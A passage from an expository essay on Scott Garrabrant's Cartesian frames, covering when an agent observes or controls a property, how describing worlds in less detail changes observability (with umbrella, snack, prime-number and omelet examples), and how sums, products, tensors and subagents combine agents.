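Whether the agent controls rain, observes it or does neither therefore depends on the frame. Some of this variation comes from where we draw the boundary. To get from C1 to C5, we count the weather as part of the agent, and to get from C1 to C4, we count the choice of umbrella as part of the environment. Neither step changes the four worlds. The step from C1 to C2 differs because it leaves the weather outside the agent and lets the agent look at the sky. We may be free to treat a person and the weather as one agent, but we can't choose whether that person can see out of the window. The theorem holds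 for all of these frames, so wherever we draw the boundary, the agent can't observe what it controls as long as something remains in the environment.

### Is this really observation?

The formal definition of observation differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The bystander in C4 could be a spectator who sees everything or a stone. Both have the same frame, so the definition makes both perfect observers. It also implies that the ruler in C5, who decides whether it rains, can't observe rain, and that the agent in C3 observes a meteor that prevents its birth.

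Garrabrant expects this complaint and replies that the theory is about which choices an agent can make, so the nearest thing to an input is a fact on which those choices can depend. Whether an agent can observe the weather depends on which options it has, not on an act like turning on a weather report. An agent with only one option trivially has every conditional policy, while an agent with too much power could falsify whatever it was trying to respond to.

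This works well for the ruler. With only one column, the only open question is what the agent will do. If the agent could consult the answer before choosing, it could do the opposite. We may still want to say that the agent knows what it has chosen, but it can't use that knowledge in making that choice.

The reply is less convincing for the stone and the meteor. It explains why the definition gives these results, but not why we should call them observation. All four rows of C3 have the same entry in the meteor column, so the agent counts as "responding" to the meteor only because its choice makes no difference when the meteor comes.

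We could repair this by requiring that the agent's choice make some difference both when S holds and when it doesn't. With that requirement, the agent in C2 still observes rain, the stone observes nothing, and no agent observes the meteor. But in C3, the agent would observe rain and sun separately but not "rain or sun", because the only alternative is the meteor, where the agent's choice makes no difference. We would therefore lose the rule that lets us combine observations. Garrabrant's version keeps that rule by accepting the empty cases, which seems reasonable for a mathematical definition as long as nobody takes "observes everything" to mean "is well informed".

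I expect the opposite error to matter more in practice. Shah calls the criterion black-or-white because a single missing policy makes a property unobservable. Suppose we delete from C2 the option of carrying an umbrella only when it is sunny, which nobody wants. The agent can still carry an umbrella exactly when it rains, so it plainly has access to the weather, but by the definition it no longer observes rain.

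An agent with unreliable information about the rain cannot observe the rain. Suppose the agent sees a fallible forecast instead of the sky, and the worlds record only the umbrella and the actual weather. The environment now has four options, one for each combination of forecast and weather. The agent can follow the forecast, but no row gives it an umbrella exactly when it rains. Its observables are the empty set and W, as in C1. This remains true even if the forecast is wrong only once in a million days, because frames contain no probabilities. If we rule out mistaken forecasts, their columns disappear and we get C2 again. If we instead keep those columns and add the forecast to the description of each world, the agent can observe the forecast but still not the rain.

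A graded measure avoids this sudden jump. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) consider an agent and an environment that take turns exchanging actions and observations. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence its later observations, and plasticity measures how much its observations can influence its later actions. Abel and colleagues prove that the information passing between the two sides divides exactly into these two directions of influence, and that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. This resembles Garrabrant's theorem but concerns total amounts rather than single properties. An agent can have some empowerment and some plasticity, just as the agent in C2 controls its umbrella and observes the rain.

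An agent that always does the same thing, like the stone, has no plasticity by Abel and colleagues' measure because its observations never affect its actions, but in Garrabrant's theory it observes everything. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, which they measure by the environment's effect on the agent's actions. No equally simple relation holds for frames, because in a frame the environment's power also includes its power over rain that the agent never notices. Abel and colleagues' measure handles partial information and gives a more natural result for the stone, but it requires a fixed list of actions and observations, which Garrabrant wanted to derive from something more basic.

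### Ensuring a property by means of a morphism

Garrabrant also restates control in terms of morphisms. For any property S, let 1_S be the frame with a single agent option b and one environment option for each world s in S, where b and s together yield s. C4 is 1_S when S is all of W. Garrabrant describes the agent of 1_S as a powerless bystander who is promised that the world will be in S.

An agent can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to its frame C. Such a morphism sends b, the only row of 1_S, to some row a of C, and it sends each column e of C back to a world h(e) in S. The morphism condition requires that h(e) = a·e, so row a lies entirely inside S, and the agent can ensure S by choosing it. Conversely, if C has a row a that lies entirely inside S, then sending b to a and each column e to the world a·e gives a morphism.

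For example, let S be {ur, us}, so that 1_S has the single row (ur, us). A morphism from 1_S to C1 sends b to "umbrella", the rain column to ur and the sun column to us. If S is {ur, nr}, there is no morphism from 1_S to C1, because C1's agent can't guarantee rain.

This gives a short proof of the earlier result that guarantees carry forward along morphisms. Composing a morphism from 1_S to C with one from C to D gives a morphism from 1_S to D. The same argument applies to prevention if we replace S with the set of worlds outside it.

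For control, Garrabrant uses a frame called 2_S, in which the agent decides only whether S holds and the environment settles the rest. It has two rows, and a column for each pair of one world inside S and one world outside it. When S is the property of having an umbrella, the matrix is:

| 2_S | ur or nr | ur or ns | us or nr | us or ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S holds | ur | ur | us | us |
| S does not hold | nr | ns | nr | ns |

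An agent controls S exactly when there is a morphism from 2_S to its frame. In C1, that morphism matches the two rows of 2_S with "umbrella" and "no umbrella", and matches rain with the first column of 2_S and sun with the last. Because morphisms compose, controllable properties also carry forward along them.

A stronger agent does not always keep the observable properties of a weaker one. Deleting columns never removes an observable property, because the rows that carried out the agent's conditional policies still do so in the remaining columns, but adding rows can remove one. Suppose the agent of C1 has committed to carrying an umbrella, so that its frame has only the row (ur, us). With one option, it observes everything, including rain. There is a morphism from this frame to C1, whose agent is stronger because it has a second option, but observes only the empty set and W. There is another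 morphism from C1 to C2, whose agent is stronger still and observes rain again.

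## What changes when the world is described in less detail?

The world ur in the umbrella frames records that the agent has an umbrella and that it rains. It omits the colour of the umbrella and whether the agent looked at the sky before picking it up. Whoever writes down a frame has to decide what its worlds record and, separately, where the agent ends. The choice of detail can change what the agent observes even if the boundary stays the same.

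### Relabelling the matrix

Suppose W is a set of detailed worlds and V is a set of less detailed ones. A function p: W → V maps each detailed world to its less detailed description. V is a coarsening of W, and W is a refinement of V, if p maps at least one world in W to each world in V. To coarsen a frame C = (A, E, ·) along p, we keep its rows and columns and replace every entry w with p(w). The result is the frame p°(C) = (A, E, ⋆) over V, where a⋆e = p(a·e).

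*Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a snack. The agent ends up with an apple (a), an orange (o) or chocolate (c). It can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment settles what is available:

| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | o | a | c | c |
| don't ask | o | a | o | a |

Now suppose we record only how much the agent enjoys its snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. Then V = {2, 3}, p(a) = p(o) = 2 and p(c) = 3. The relabelled rows are (2, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 2). The first two columns are now identical, and so are the last two, so the biextensional collapse is smaller:

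| | only fruit | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Once the descriptions of the worlds no longer included the kind of fruit, the environments that differed only in that respect became duplicates, so nobody had to decide separately that the kind of fruit was irrelevant.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that if p assigns each world a pair of utilities, one for each player, the coarsened frame looks exactly like the table for a two-player game.

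### What survives

Coarsening can hide differences between frames, but it never creates any. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth of Garrabrant's 2020 posts, proves that frames that are equivalent over the detailed worlds W stay equivalent over the coarse worlds V. A morphism over W is also a morphism over V, with the same functions g and h, because if applying g and applying h lead to the same detailed world, they also lead to the same coarse one.

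Frames that differ over the detailed set of worlds W can become equivalent when the world is described in less detail. Suppose the agent learns that there are no apples, which removes both columns with apples. Over W this makes the agent stronger, since it can now guarantee that it won't get an apple. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one but none in the other direction. If we record only enjoyment, both frames collapse to the same two-by-two matrix, so learning that there are no apples no longer makes the agent stronger.

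Some properties, such as "the snack is fruit", can be stated at both levels. This one is {a, o} in W and {2} in V, and a detailed world is in the first set exactly when its coarse description is in the second. For such properties, what the agent can ensure or control is the same at both levels, because a row lies entirely inside {a, o} exactly when its relabelled version contains only 2s. The agent can ensure fruit at both levels by not asking for chocolate, but can't ensure chocolate at either. "The snack is an apple" has no counterpart in V, so we can't ask at that level whether the agent controls it.

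Observability carries over only from the detailed description to the coarse one. Let S in W and T in V be such a pair, and suppose the agent can observe S in C. Each of its conditional policies on S copies detailed worlds from two other options. Identical detailed worlds have identical coarse descriptions, so every such policy still works after the relabelling, and the agent can observe T in p°(C). The reverse argument fails because different detailed worlds can have the same coarse description. Garrabrant gives an example where this difference matters.

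### A prime number and a hot machine

An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The environment chooses either a prime or a nonprime number. Each of the eight possible worlds is labeled with three letters: P or N for the number, A or I for an accurate or inaccurate answer, and H or C for whether the machine ends up hot or cool. The AI has six strategies. It can work out whether the number is prime, which heats the machine, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can give either answer without thinking and stay cool. Or it can waste energy and then give either answer.

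| Strategy | prime | not prime | prime, heat ignored | not prime, heat ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work it out, answer correctly | PAH | NAH | PA | NA |
| work it out, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH | PI | NI |
| don't think, say "prime" | PAC | NIC | PA | NI |
| don't think, say "not prime" | PIC | NAC | PI | NA |
| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH | PA | NI |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH | PI | NA |

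The first two columns of worlds show the full frame, and the last two show its coarsening, which drops the third letter and so ignores heat. The wasteful strategies then duplicate the thoughtless ones, leaving four distinct rows, one for each way of combining PA or PI with NA or NI. The umbrella frame C2 has the same pattern, with the weather in place of the number, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime in the coarsened frame.

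When the worlds include heat, the machine cannot always choose between two strategies according to whether the number is prime. For example, a policy that follows "don't think, say 'prime'" for primes and "don't think, say 'not prime'" for other numbers would need the row (PAC, NAC), in which the machine is right both times and stays cool. No strategy has that row, and the only strategy that is right both times has the row (PAH, NAH), in which the machine is hot. The coarse frame leaves out heat, so the two rows are the same there.

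The AI has the same abilities in both halves of the table. In both, it can guarantee an accurate answer, which it could not do without some access to the number. It fails to observe primality at the detailed level because it also has cool strategies, and a cool machine can't have worked anything out. If the AI committed to always running hot, it would keep four strategies. These contain every combination of PAH or PIH with NAH or NIH, so it would then observe primality at the detailed level too.

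### Can we identify an agent by its inputs?

In the prime example, a customer who cares only about the answers and an engineer who also monitors the temperature describe the same machine, with the same six strategies and the same boundary between it and its environment. But by Garrabrant's definition, the number is an input only in the customer's description. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* concludes that what is observable depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the thing observed. Something inside the agent differs between following a conditional policy and following a constant one, and the agent counts as observing only if the description ignores that difference. This dependence on description is a problem for anyone trying to find an agent's boundary by looking for where information enters it.

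The umbrella frame C2 depends on the same omission. Suppose its worlds also included whether the agent looked at the sky, and the agent looked only when its policy required it. The agent would have to look in order to carry an umbrella only when it rains, but not to carry one always or never. No row would then exactly match "always carry" when it rains and "never carry" when it doesn't, so the agent would no longer observe rain.

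Suppose the worlds are detailed enough to record which option the agent chose, so that no world appears in two different rows. An agent with at least two options can then observe only properties that are inevitable or impossible in its frame. Suppose it can observe S, and let a₀ and a₁ be two different options. The agent then has an option a that follows a₀ where S holds and a₁ where S doesn't. If S holds anywhere in row a, then a shares a world with a₀, so a is a₀. If S fails anywhere in row a, then a is a₁ by the same argument. Since a₀ and a₁ are different, S must either hold throughout row a or fail throughout it. By the column lemma of the previous section, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so S holds everywhere in the matrix or nowhere.

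A complete physical description of an agent would presumably include its memory, which would usually contain a record of the choice. An agent can therefore observe something, in this sense, only in descriptions that leave out some of the agent's workings.

This could be a reason to reject the definition, since in the ordinary sense the AI receives the number whether or not anyone measures its temperature. A weaker condition, that the AI can make its answer vary with the number, holds at both levels. But that condition requires the answer, rather than the temperature, to vary, so it also relies on a decision about which features of the agent matter. Outputs are more stable than inputs here, because two descriptions that can both express a property agree about whether the agent controls it.

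### Filling the detail back in

Going from less detail to more is harder, because one coarse world can describe several detailed ones. If the agent's enjoyment is 2, it may have eaten an apple or an orange. Garrabrant's solution is to let the environment decide. It requires an auxiliary frame D over W whose agent options are the coarse worlds in V. For the snack, D could be:

| D | the fruit is apples | the fruit is oranges |
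|---|---|---|
| enjoyment 2 | a | o |
| enjoyment 3 | c | c |

Now let Z = (B, F, ⋆) be any frame over V, and let E be the set of D's environment options. The construction D° turns Z into a frame over W:

D°(Z) = (B, F × E, ⋄), where b⋄(f, e) = (b⋆f)·e.

The agent's option b and the environment's option f first determine a coarse world in Z. That world selects a row of D, and e selects the column. The agent has the same options as before, but the environment now chooses both f, as it already did in Z, and e, which fills in the detail.

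Let Z be the two-by-two enjoyment frame. If the agent asks for chocolate and there is only fruit, Z gives 2, which D turns into an apple or an orange. If there is chocolate, Z gives 3, which D turns into chocolate in either case. This row is therefore (a, o, c, c), and the same steps give (a, o, a, o) for the other row. Together they form the original snack frame with its columns in a different order.

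This worked because the environment was already choosing the fruit. It fails in the prime example, where D would need sixteen environment options, one for each way of assigning "hot" or "cool" to the four coarse worlds. D° restores all eight detailed worlds, but the environment now sets the temperature, so the AI can no longer keep itself cool. The AI in D° also observes primality, because its four rows still combine in every way. Primality is therefore observable in only one of the two frames over these eight worlds, but both have the same coarse version up to equivalence, so nobody could tell from that version which frame it came from.

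*Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves that the opposite order, refining a frame in this way and then coarsening it, gives back the original frame, up to equivalence. The definition of D° doesn't require the new worlds to be more detailed, though. If D's environment has only one option, D is a function from one set of worlds to another, and D° relabels the matrix as p° does. Garrabrant also uses D° to define subagents, with D's options standing for what a whole team does.

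### Savage's small worlds

Decision theorists knew about the problem of detail long before Cartesian frames. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, set out and revise, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. A small decision problem is therefore again a matrix. In Savage's own example, someone making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten:

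| | sixth egg good | sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |
| break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |

The saucer is a way to find out whether the egg is good. If we ignore the washing-up, using the saucer amounts to the policy "into the bowl if the egg is good, away if it is rotten". If we record the washing-up, no act exactly matches that policy, because the policy combines two acts that leave no saucer to wash. The heat in the prime example has the same effect as the dirty saucer.

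Savage's theory needs conditional policies like this one. As Gaifman and Liu note, Savage assumed that for any two acts and any event, some third act agrees with the first if the event occurs and with the second if it doesn't. If a frame's worlds record the state, this means that the agent can observe every event. The prime example satisfies the assumption only when we ignore heat.

Savage (1972) discusses "small worlds" in *The Foundations of Statistics*. A small world contains only states, acts and outcomes that the agent knows about. A larger world includes finer distinctions, perhaps some for which the agent has no concepts. The problem is what guarantees that the best act in the small world is also the best in the larger one. *Cartesian Frames* presents this as a question about levels of description.

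Savage did not assume that describing the world in less detail changes anything. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Binmore recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, although modern Bayesians treat it as the rational way to make any choice. One difficulty with larger worlds is the number of policies to compare. Savage summed up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", in a passage that Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) reprints. An agent that takes this advice literally compares complete policies before it acts. Ten yes-or-no facts about the weather give 1,024 possible environments, so an agent deciding whether to take an umbrella based on those facts has 2^1,024 policies to compare.

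In the snack frame, leaving out detail is harmless if the agent cares only about enjoyment, because any two detailed worlds with the same label are then equally good, and every act has the same expected value at both levels. For example, suppose the four original environments have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in the order of the table. The merged columns then have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and in either frame asking for chocolate is worth 2.7, while not asking is worth 2.

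A coarse description of the world causes problems when it lumps together outcomes that the agent would value differently. Suppose chocolate keeps the agent awake half the time, and chocolate followed by a bad night is worth 0. Chocolate is then worth 1.5 on average and asking for it is worth 1.65, so the agent should take the fruit.

A rival theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker removes part of the difficulty. It makes the desirability of a coarse proposition the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of its finer parts. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* observes, the result does not depend on how we divide the propositions. An agent whose values fit this theory would have valued chocolate at 1.5 from the start, but only if it had thought of the bad nights.

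*Cartesian Frames* follows the philosopher James Joyce in approaching the problem through moves between levels of description, which it makes using p° and D°. These tools track exactly which options lead to which worlds, but without probabilities or utilities they cannot supply the guarantee on their own. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, gives a reason not to expect one. He regards a small world as a framework that people construct to make judgments, and an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares their decision to a gambler's in a game of chance. Only some of these arguments are convincing, so anyone who leaves out the washing-up has to argue that it doesn't matter for the decision at hand.

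## How are agents combined, and when is one part of another?

Leaving out detail can also hide who did what, which matters when we combine two agents into one. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button. The worlds record only whether somebody pressed it, so W contains just "yes" and "no". In Alice's frame C, Bob is part of the environment:

| C | someone else presses | nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
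| Alice presses | yes | yes |
| Alice holds back | yes | no |

Bob is in the same position, so his frame D is this table with his name in place of Alice's. Each of them can ensure a yes, but neither can prevent one.

As before, let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). We can combine them into an agent who picks one of the two positions to act in, an agent who must be ready for either, or an agent who acts in both at once.

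### The sum and the product

The sum gives the new agent every option that either of the old agents had, and the new agent uses only one of them. Since it could act as either Alice or Bob, each of the environment's options pairs a column of C, used if the agent acts as Alice, with a column of D, used if it acts as Bob.

C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄), where x⋄(e, f) = x·e if x is in A, and x⋆f if x is in B.

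The symbol ⊔ stands for a union that keeps the elements of the two sets apart even if they have the same names. For Alice and Bob, the sum is:

| C ⊕ D | someone else presses in either case | only if the agent acts as Alice | only if the agent acts as Bob | in neither case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| act as Alice, press | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| act as Alice, hold back | yes | yes | no | no |
| act as Bob, press | yes | yes | yes | yes |
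| act as Bob, hold back | yes | no | yes | no |

In the two middle columns, what the rest of the world does depends on whose position the agent takes. Shah gives the example in the Alignment Newsletter of someone deciding about dinner, who combines an agent that picks a restaurant with one that picks a recipe.

The product reverses the roles. The environment decides which position the agent will occupy, and the agent needs a plan for each.

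C & D = (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄), where (a, b)⋄x = a·x if x is in E, and b⋆x if x is in F.

An agent that plans to press as Alice and hold back as Bob has the row (yes, yes, yes, no), with Alice's two columns first. The umbrella frame C2 is the product of its rainy half and its sunny half. The slides for *Cartesian Frames* show that product and sum are duals, since C & D = (C\* ⊕ D\*)\*. This means you can form a product by swapping agent and environment in both frames, taking the sum, and swapping back.

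There is a morphism from C to the sum and another from D, so the sum's agent is at least as strong as both Alice and Bob. Garrabrant proves that it is the weakest such agent, meaning that the sum has a morphism to any other frame whose agent is at least as strong as both. The product's agent is the strongest one that is no stronger than either of them.

### The tensor

Neither operation lets Alice and Bob act together. The product has the right options, because each one specifies a choice for Alice and a choice for Bob, but only one of the two choices ever takes effect. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), the seventh post in Garrabrant's series, illustrates joint action with a mining robot and a drilling robot, each with an override mode. The tensor represents a supervisor who controls both robots at once.

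The team decides what Alice does and what Bob does, so its options are the pairs in A × B. Its columns are harder to find. Suppose everything outside the team is settled. Whatever Bob then does completes Alice's environment and so selects one of her columns, which gives a function h: B → E. Whatever Alice does likewise selects one of Bob's columns, which gives a function g: A → F. If Alice does a and Bob does b, we can look up the result in her table or in his, and both must give the same world:

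a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) for every a in A and every b in B.

This is the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from C to D\*, the dual of Bob's frame. The tensor has one column for each such morphism, and Garrabrant writes the set of these morphisms as hom(C, D\*).

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D\*), ⋄), where (a, b)⋄(g, h) = a·h(b) = b⋆g(a).

For the button there are four possible functions g and four possible functions h, so we have sixteen pairs to check against the four things the team can do:

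- If both press, both tables give yes, whatever g and h are.
- If only Alice presses, her table gives yes in either column. Bob's table must also give yes in his "holds back" row, so g has to send "Alice presses" to "someone else presses".
- If only Bob presses, the same reasoning shows that h has to send "Bob presses" to "someone else presses".
- If both hold back, the tables agree only if g and h both select "someone else presses" or both select "nobody else presses".

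Only two pairs remain, and they are the two columns of the tensor:

| C ⊗ D | nobody outside the team presses | someone outside the team presses |
|---|---|---|
| both press | yes | yes |
| only Alice presses | yes | yes |
| only Bob presses | yes | yes |
| neither presses | no | yes |

In the first column the result is yes only if Alice or Bob presses. In the second it is yes whatever they do.

### A third person who may not exist

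If Alice and Bob are the only people near the button, the second column should not be there, because the "someone else" in Alice's frame is Bob and the "someone else" in Bob's frame is Alice. But as Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter, the two frames alone don't rule out a third person, Charlie, who might also press the button.

Garrabrant calls such columns spurious, but says they are spurious only because of our interpretation. In his version, pressing the button destroys the Earth. If the game had three people, the column where the Earth is destroyed regardless would be correct.

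Without the extra column, Alice and Bob control whether anyone presses the button, since they can both hold back. With it, they can ensure a yes but can't prevent one. Three of the tensor's rows are identical, and merging them leaves the rows (yes, yes) and (no, yes), which is Alice's own frame with its columns swapped. Under the tensor, then, Alice gains nothing from teaming up with Bob. That is right if Charlie exists but wrong otherwise. Whether he exists is a matter of fact, while we can choose whether to draw the boundary around Alice or around both her and Bob.

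A sub-tensor is what remains after we delete some of the tensor's columns, provided we don't delete too many. It keeps all the rows and a set X of the columns. If we then move Bob back into the environment, we must recover Alice's frame, and if we move Alice back, we must recover Bob's:

C ≃ (A, B × X, •), where a•(b, x) = (a, b)⋄x, and D ≃ (B, A × X, ∘), where b∘(a, x) = (a, b)⋄x.

Here ≃ stands for biextensional equivalence. The button's tensor has two columns, so there are four sets X to try. If we keep neither column, no worlds are left. If we keep only the second, every entry is yes, and we can't recover a frame for Alice in which no is possible. Keeping only the first column works, because moving Bob into the environment gives the rows (yes, yes) and (yes, no). Keeping both also works, because the additional columns in Alice's frame are duplicates. The two sub-tensors are the team without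 Charlie and the team with him. The definition excludes the other two sets, but to choose between these two teams we need a fact that neither frame contains.

### Recording who pressed

Now let the worlds record who pressed the button: both, Alice, Bob or nobody. Alice's frame becomes:

| | Bob presses | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | both | Alice |
| Alice holds back | Bob | nobody |

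Bob's frame is the transpose of Alice's, with the rows (both, Bob) and (Alice, nobody). If both press, the world must appear in Alice's row (both, Alice) and in Bob's row (both, Bob), so it must be "both". If neither presses, the only world their rows share is "nobody". These two cases fix every value of g and h, and the resulting pair also satisfies the condition in the other two cases. The tensor now has one column, (both, Alice, Bob, nobody), so it is exactly the two-person team.

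This worked because the four worlds don't record Charlie's choice. If they did, the tensor would have a second, distinct column. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* works through such a case, in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party and each of eight worlds lists who votes in favour. Of the 256 pairs of functions between Jack's frame and the dual of Kate's, only two are morphisms, one for each way Luke can vote. The tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames is the dual of Luke's frame, as it should be, since only Luke is outside the team.

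Suppose next that they have the party if a majority wants it, and that we record only whether the party happens. If we combine Jack's and Kate's frames first and then discard the votes, the team's frame has two columns, one for each way Luke can vote. If he votes against, the party happens only when both Jack and Kate want it, and if he votes in favour, it happens when either does. If we discard the votes first and then combine the frames, we get six columns. Of the four extra columns, one has the party always happening, one has it never happening, one has it depend only on Jack, and one has it depend only on Kate.

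Those four columns would be correct under a different system, in which chance determines whether the majority rules or one voter becomes dictator. Once we ignore the votes, Jack's frame is the same under both systems, up to equivalence, and so is Kate's. So no rule for building a team from these coarse frames could give the right answer for both. Sums and products, however, come out the same whether we coarsen before or after combining.

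Sums can have spurious columns too, and for them recording more detail can make matters worse. Take the frame with four worlds and suppose Alice commits to pressing, which leaves her only the row (both, Alice), or to holding back, which leaves her (Bob, nobody). An agent who can still become either of these committed Alices should simply be Alice. But their sum is:

| | Bob presses either way | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite | Bob holds back either way |
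|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | both | both | Alice | Alice |
| Alice holds back | Bob | nobody | Bob | nobody |

The two middle columns require Bob to see what Alice does. Garrabrant finds the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. The remedy is a sub-sum, which keeps all the rows and enough columns that each agent's rows alone still give that agent's frame. Here, all four worlds must appear, and seven of the sixteen sets of columns qualify. One is Alice's real frame, and another has just the two middle columns, so that Bob always reacts to Alice. If we record only yes and no, the problem disappears, because pressing gives a yes whatever Bob does and the sum collapses to Alice's original frame.

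### Two definitions of a subagent

Given two frames over the same worlds, we can also ask whether one frame's agent is part of the other's. *Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a corporation in which a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department and of the corporation, but not of the finance department.

The first definition of a subagent uses the frame ⊥, whose agent picks the world. The agent's options are the worlds in W, and the environment has a single option j, with w·j = w. The ruler in the umbrella frame C5 was such an agent. A frame C is a subagent of a frame D, written C ◃ D, if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by a morphism from D to ⊥.

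A morphism from C to ⊥ corresponds to a column of C. It sends j back to some column e, and the morphism condition then forces it to send each option a to the world a·e. Morphisms from D to ⊥ likewise correspond to columns of D. The definition therefore requires that for every column e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D such that h(f) = e.

Garrabrant's example is a football player and the player's team. C is the player's frame and D is the team's. Each column of C is a situation the player may face, and it specifies what the teammates, the opponents, the referee and the weather do. The morphism determines the teammates' part, because g turns each choice by the player into a complete choice by the team. The column f of D determines everything outside the team. The player is a subagent of the team if every column of C can be divided this way.

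In the second definition, C ◃ D if C ≃ D°(Z) for some frame Z whose worlds are the options of D. Z describes how the player and the rest of the team together determine what the team does. D°, the construction from the previous section, then combines the team's action with the team's environment to determine the final outcome. If Z = (A, X, ⋄), where X is the set of things the teammates may do, the entry of D°(Z) in row a and column (x, f) is (a⋄x)⋆f. Garrabrant describes this as a game in which the stakes are another agent's choice.

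For the button, let D be the two-person team in its one-column version, and let Z be:

| Z | Bob presses | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | both press | only Alice presses |
| Alice holds back | only Bob presses | neither presses |

The entries are the team's options. Replacing each option with the world it produces gives the rows (yes, yes) and (yes, no), which is Alice's frame. The first definition leads to the same conclusion. Bob presses in one morphism from Alice's frame to the team's and holds back in another, and each morphism accounts for one of Alice's two columns.

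To see that the definitions agree in general, let X be the set of all morphisms from C to D, and let a⋄(g, h) = g(a). The entry of D°(Z) in row a and column ((g, h), f) is g(a)⋆f, which equals a·h(f) by the morphism condition, so each column of D°(Z) is a copy of a column of C. If C satisfies the first definition, every column of C appears, so D°(Z) is C with some columns repeated and the two are equivalent. Conversely, for any Z, each column x of Z gives a morphism from D°(Z) to D that sends a to a⋄x and f to (x, f). Every column of D°(Z) is the image of some f under one of these morphisms, so D°(Z) satisfies the first definition, and Garrabrant proves that any frame equivalent to it does too.

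### How much does "part of" mean here?

An agent can be weaker than another without being its subagent. The earlier frame that allows a deal has a morphism to the single cell containing "default", but its agent is not a subagent of that cell's agent, because no such morphism maps the cell's only environment to the column in which a deal is possible.

Even so, the subagent relation is easy to satisfy. Every frame over W is a subagent of ⊥, the frame whose agent decides everything, and this includes a frame that puts the weather in the agent's position. Finding that something is a subagent of a larger agent is therefore no evidence that the larger agent is worth talking about.

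Two different agents can also be subagents of each other. In Garrabrant's example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide, so her frame has the rows (cake, cake), (pie, pie) and (cake, pie), with a column for each choice Bob might make. The team of Alice and Bob chooses cake or pie, and Alice is a subagent of that team. If Alice commits to not letting Bob decide, her frame has only two rows, one all cake and one all pie, and merging the identical columns gives the team's frame. An agent with a commitment counts as a subagent of the same agent without it, so the team is also a subagent of Alice. The two frames are not equivalent, because only Alice's has an option that leaves the dessert up to Bob.

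A team member is a subagent of the team, and an agent that has made a commitment is a subagent of its earlier self. "Subagent" therefore doesn't just mean a physical part, as a wheel is part of a car. Garrabrant argues that we should think of the two relationships mainly as one concept, and cites the simplicity of the first definition as partial support. Shah found the general definition too unintuitive to include in his summary and described only the two special cases, which behave differently.

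### Commitment and membership

An additive subagent has fewer options but faces the same environment. Picture a function f: Y × Z → W as a table with a row for each element of Y and a column for each element of Z, and let X be some of the rows. C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◃+ D, if we can find a table for which D is equivalent to the whole and C to the rows in X:

D ≃ (Y, Z, •), with y•z = f(y, z)

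C ≃ (X, Z, ⋄), with x⋄z = f(x, z).

So, up to equivalence, we get C by deleting rows from D. The Alice who has committed to pressing is an additive subagent of the Alice who hasn't. Similarly, in *Cartesian Frames*, the driver's frame without the countryside road could represent her after she has promised not to take it. The definition doesn't require the commitment to be deliberate, or to come later than the full set of options.

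A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. Let X contain the member's options, Y the options of the rest of the team, and Z those of everything else. A function f: X × Y × Z → W gives the world that results from all three. C is a multiplicative subagent of D, written C ◃× D, if some choice of X, Y, Z and f makes C equivalent to the member's frame and D equivalent to the team's:

C ≃ (X, Y × Z, ⋄), with x⋄(y, z) = f(x, y, z)

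D ≃ (X × Y, Z, •), with (x, y)•z = f(x, y, z).

The two frames differ only in whether Y belongs to the agent or the environment. For the two-person button team, X is the set of Alice's possible actions, Y is the set of Bob's, and Z has one element.

According to Garrabrant, additive subagents have fewer options, while multiplicative subagents have less refined ones. When Alice holds back, she narrows down what the team does without fully determining it. The names come from the operations, since an additive subagent is one of the two frames in some sub-sum, and a multiplicative subagent is one of the two in some sub-tensor.

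A member's frame and the team's frame are built from the same f, so they contain the same worlds. If two frames contain different worlds, neither agent is a member of the other in this sense. For example, if Alice commits to pressing, her frame contains only the world yes, so the committed Alice is not a member of the original Alice in the way that a player is a member of a team.

If a player C is a multiplicative subagent of a team D, then the team's environment D\* is also a multiplicative subagent of the player's environment C\*. In the example, the player faces the opposing side and the weather, as the team does, along with the player's own teammates. The proof only requires exchanging X and Z in the definition. Garrabrant shows that this symmetry is enough to define membership, because C ◃× D exactly when C ◃ D and D\* ◃ C\*.

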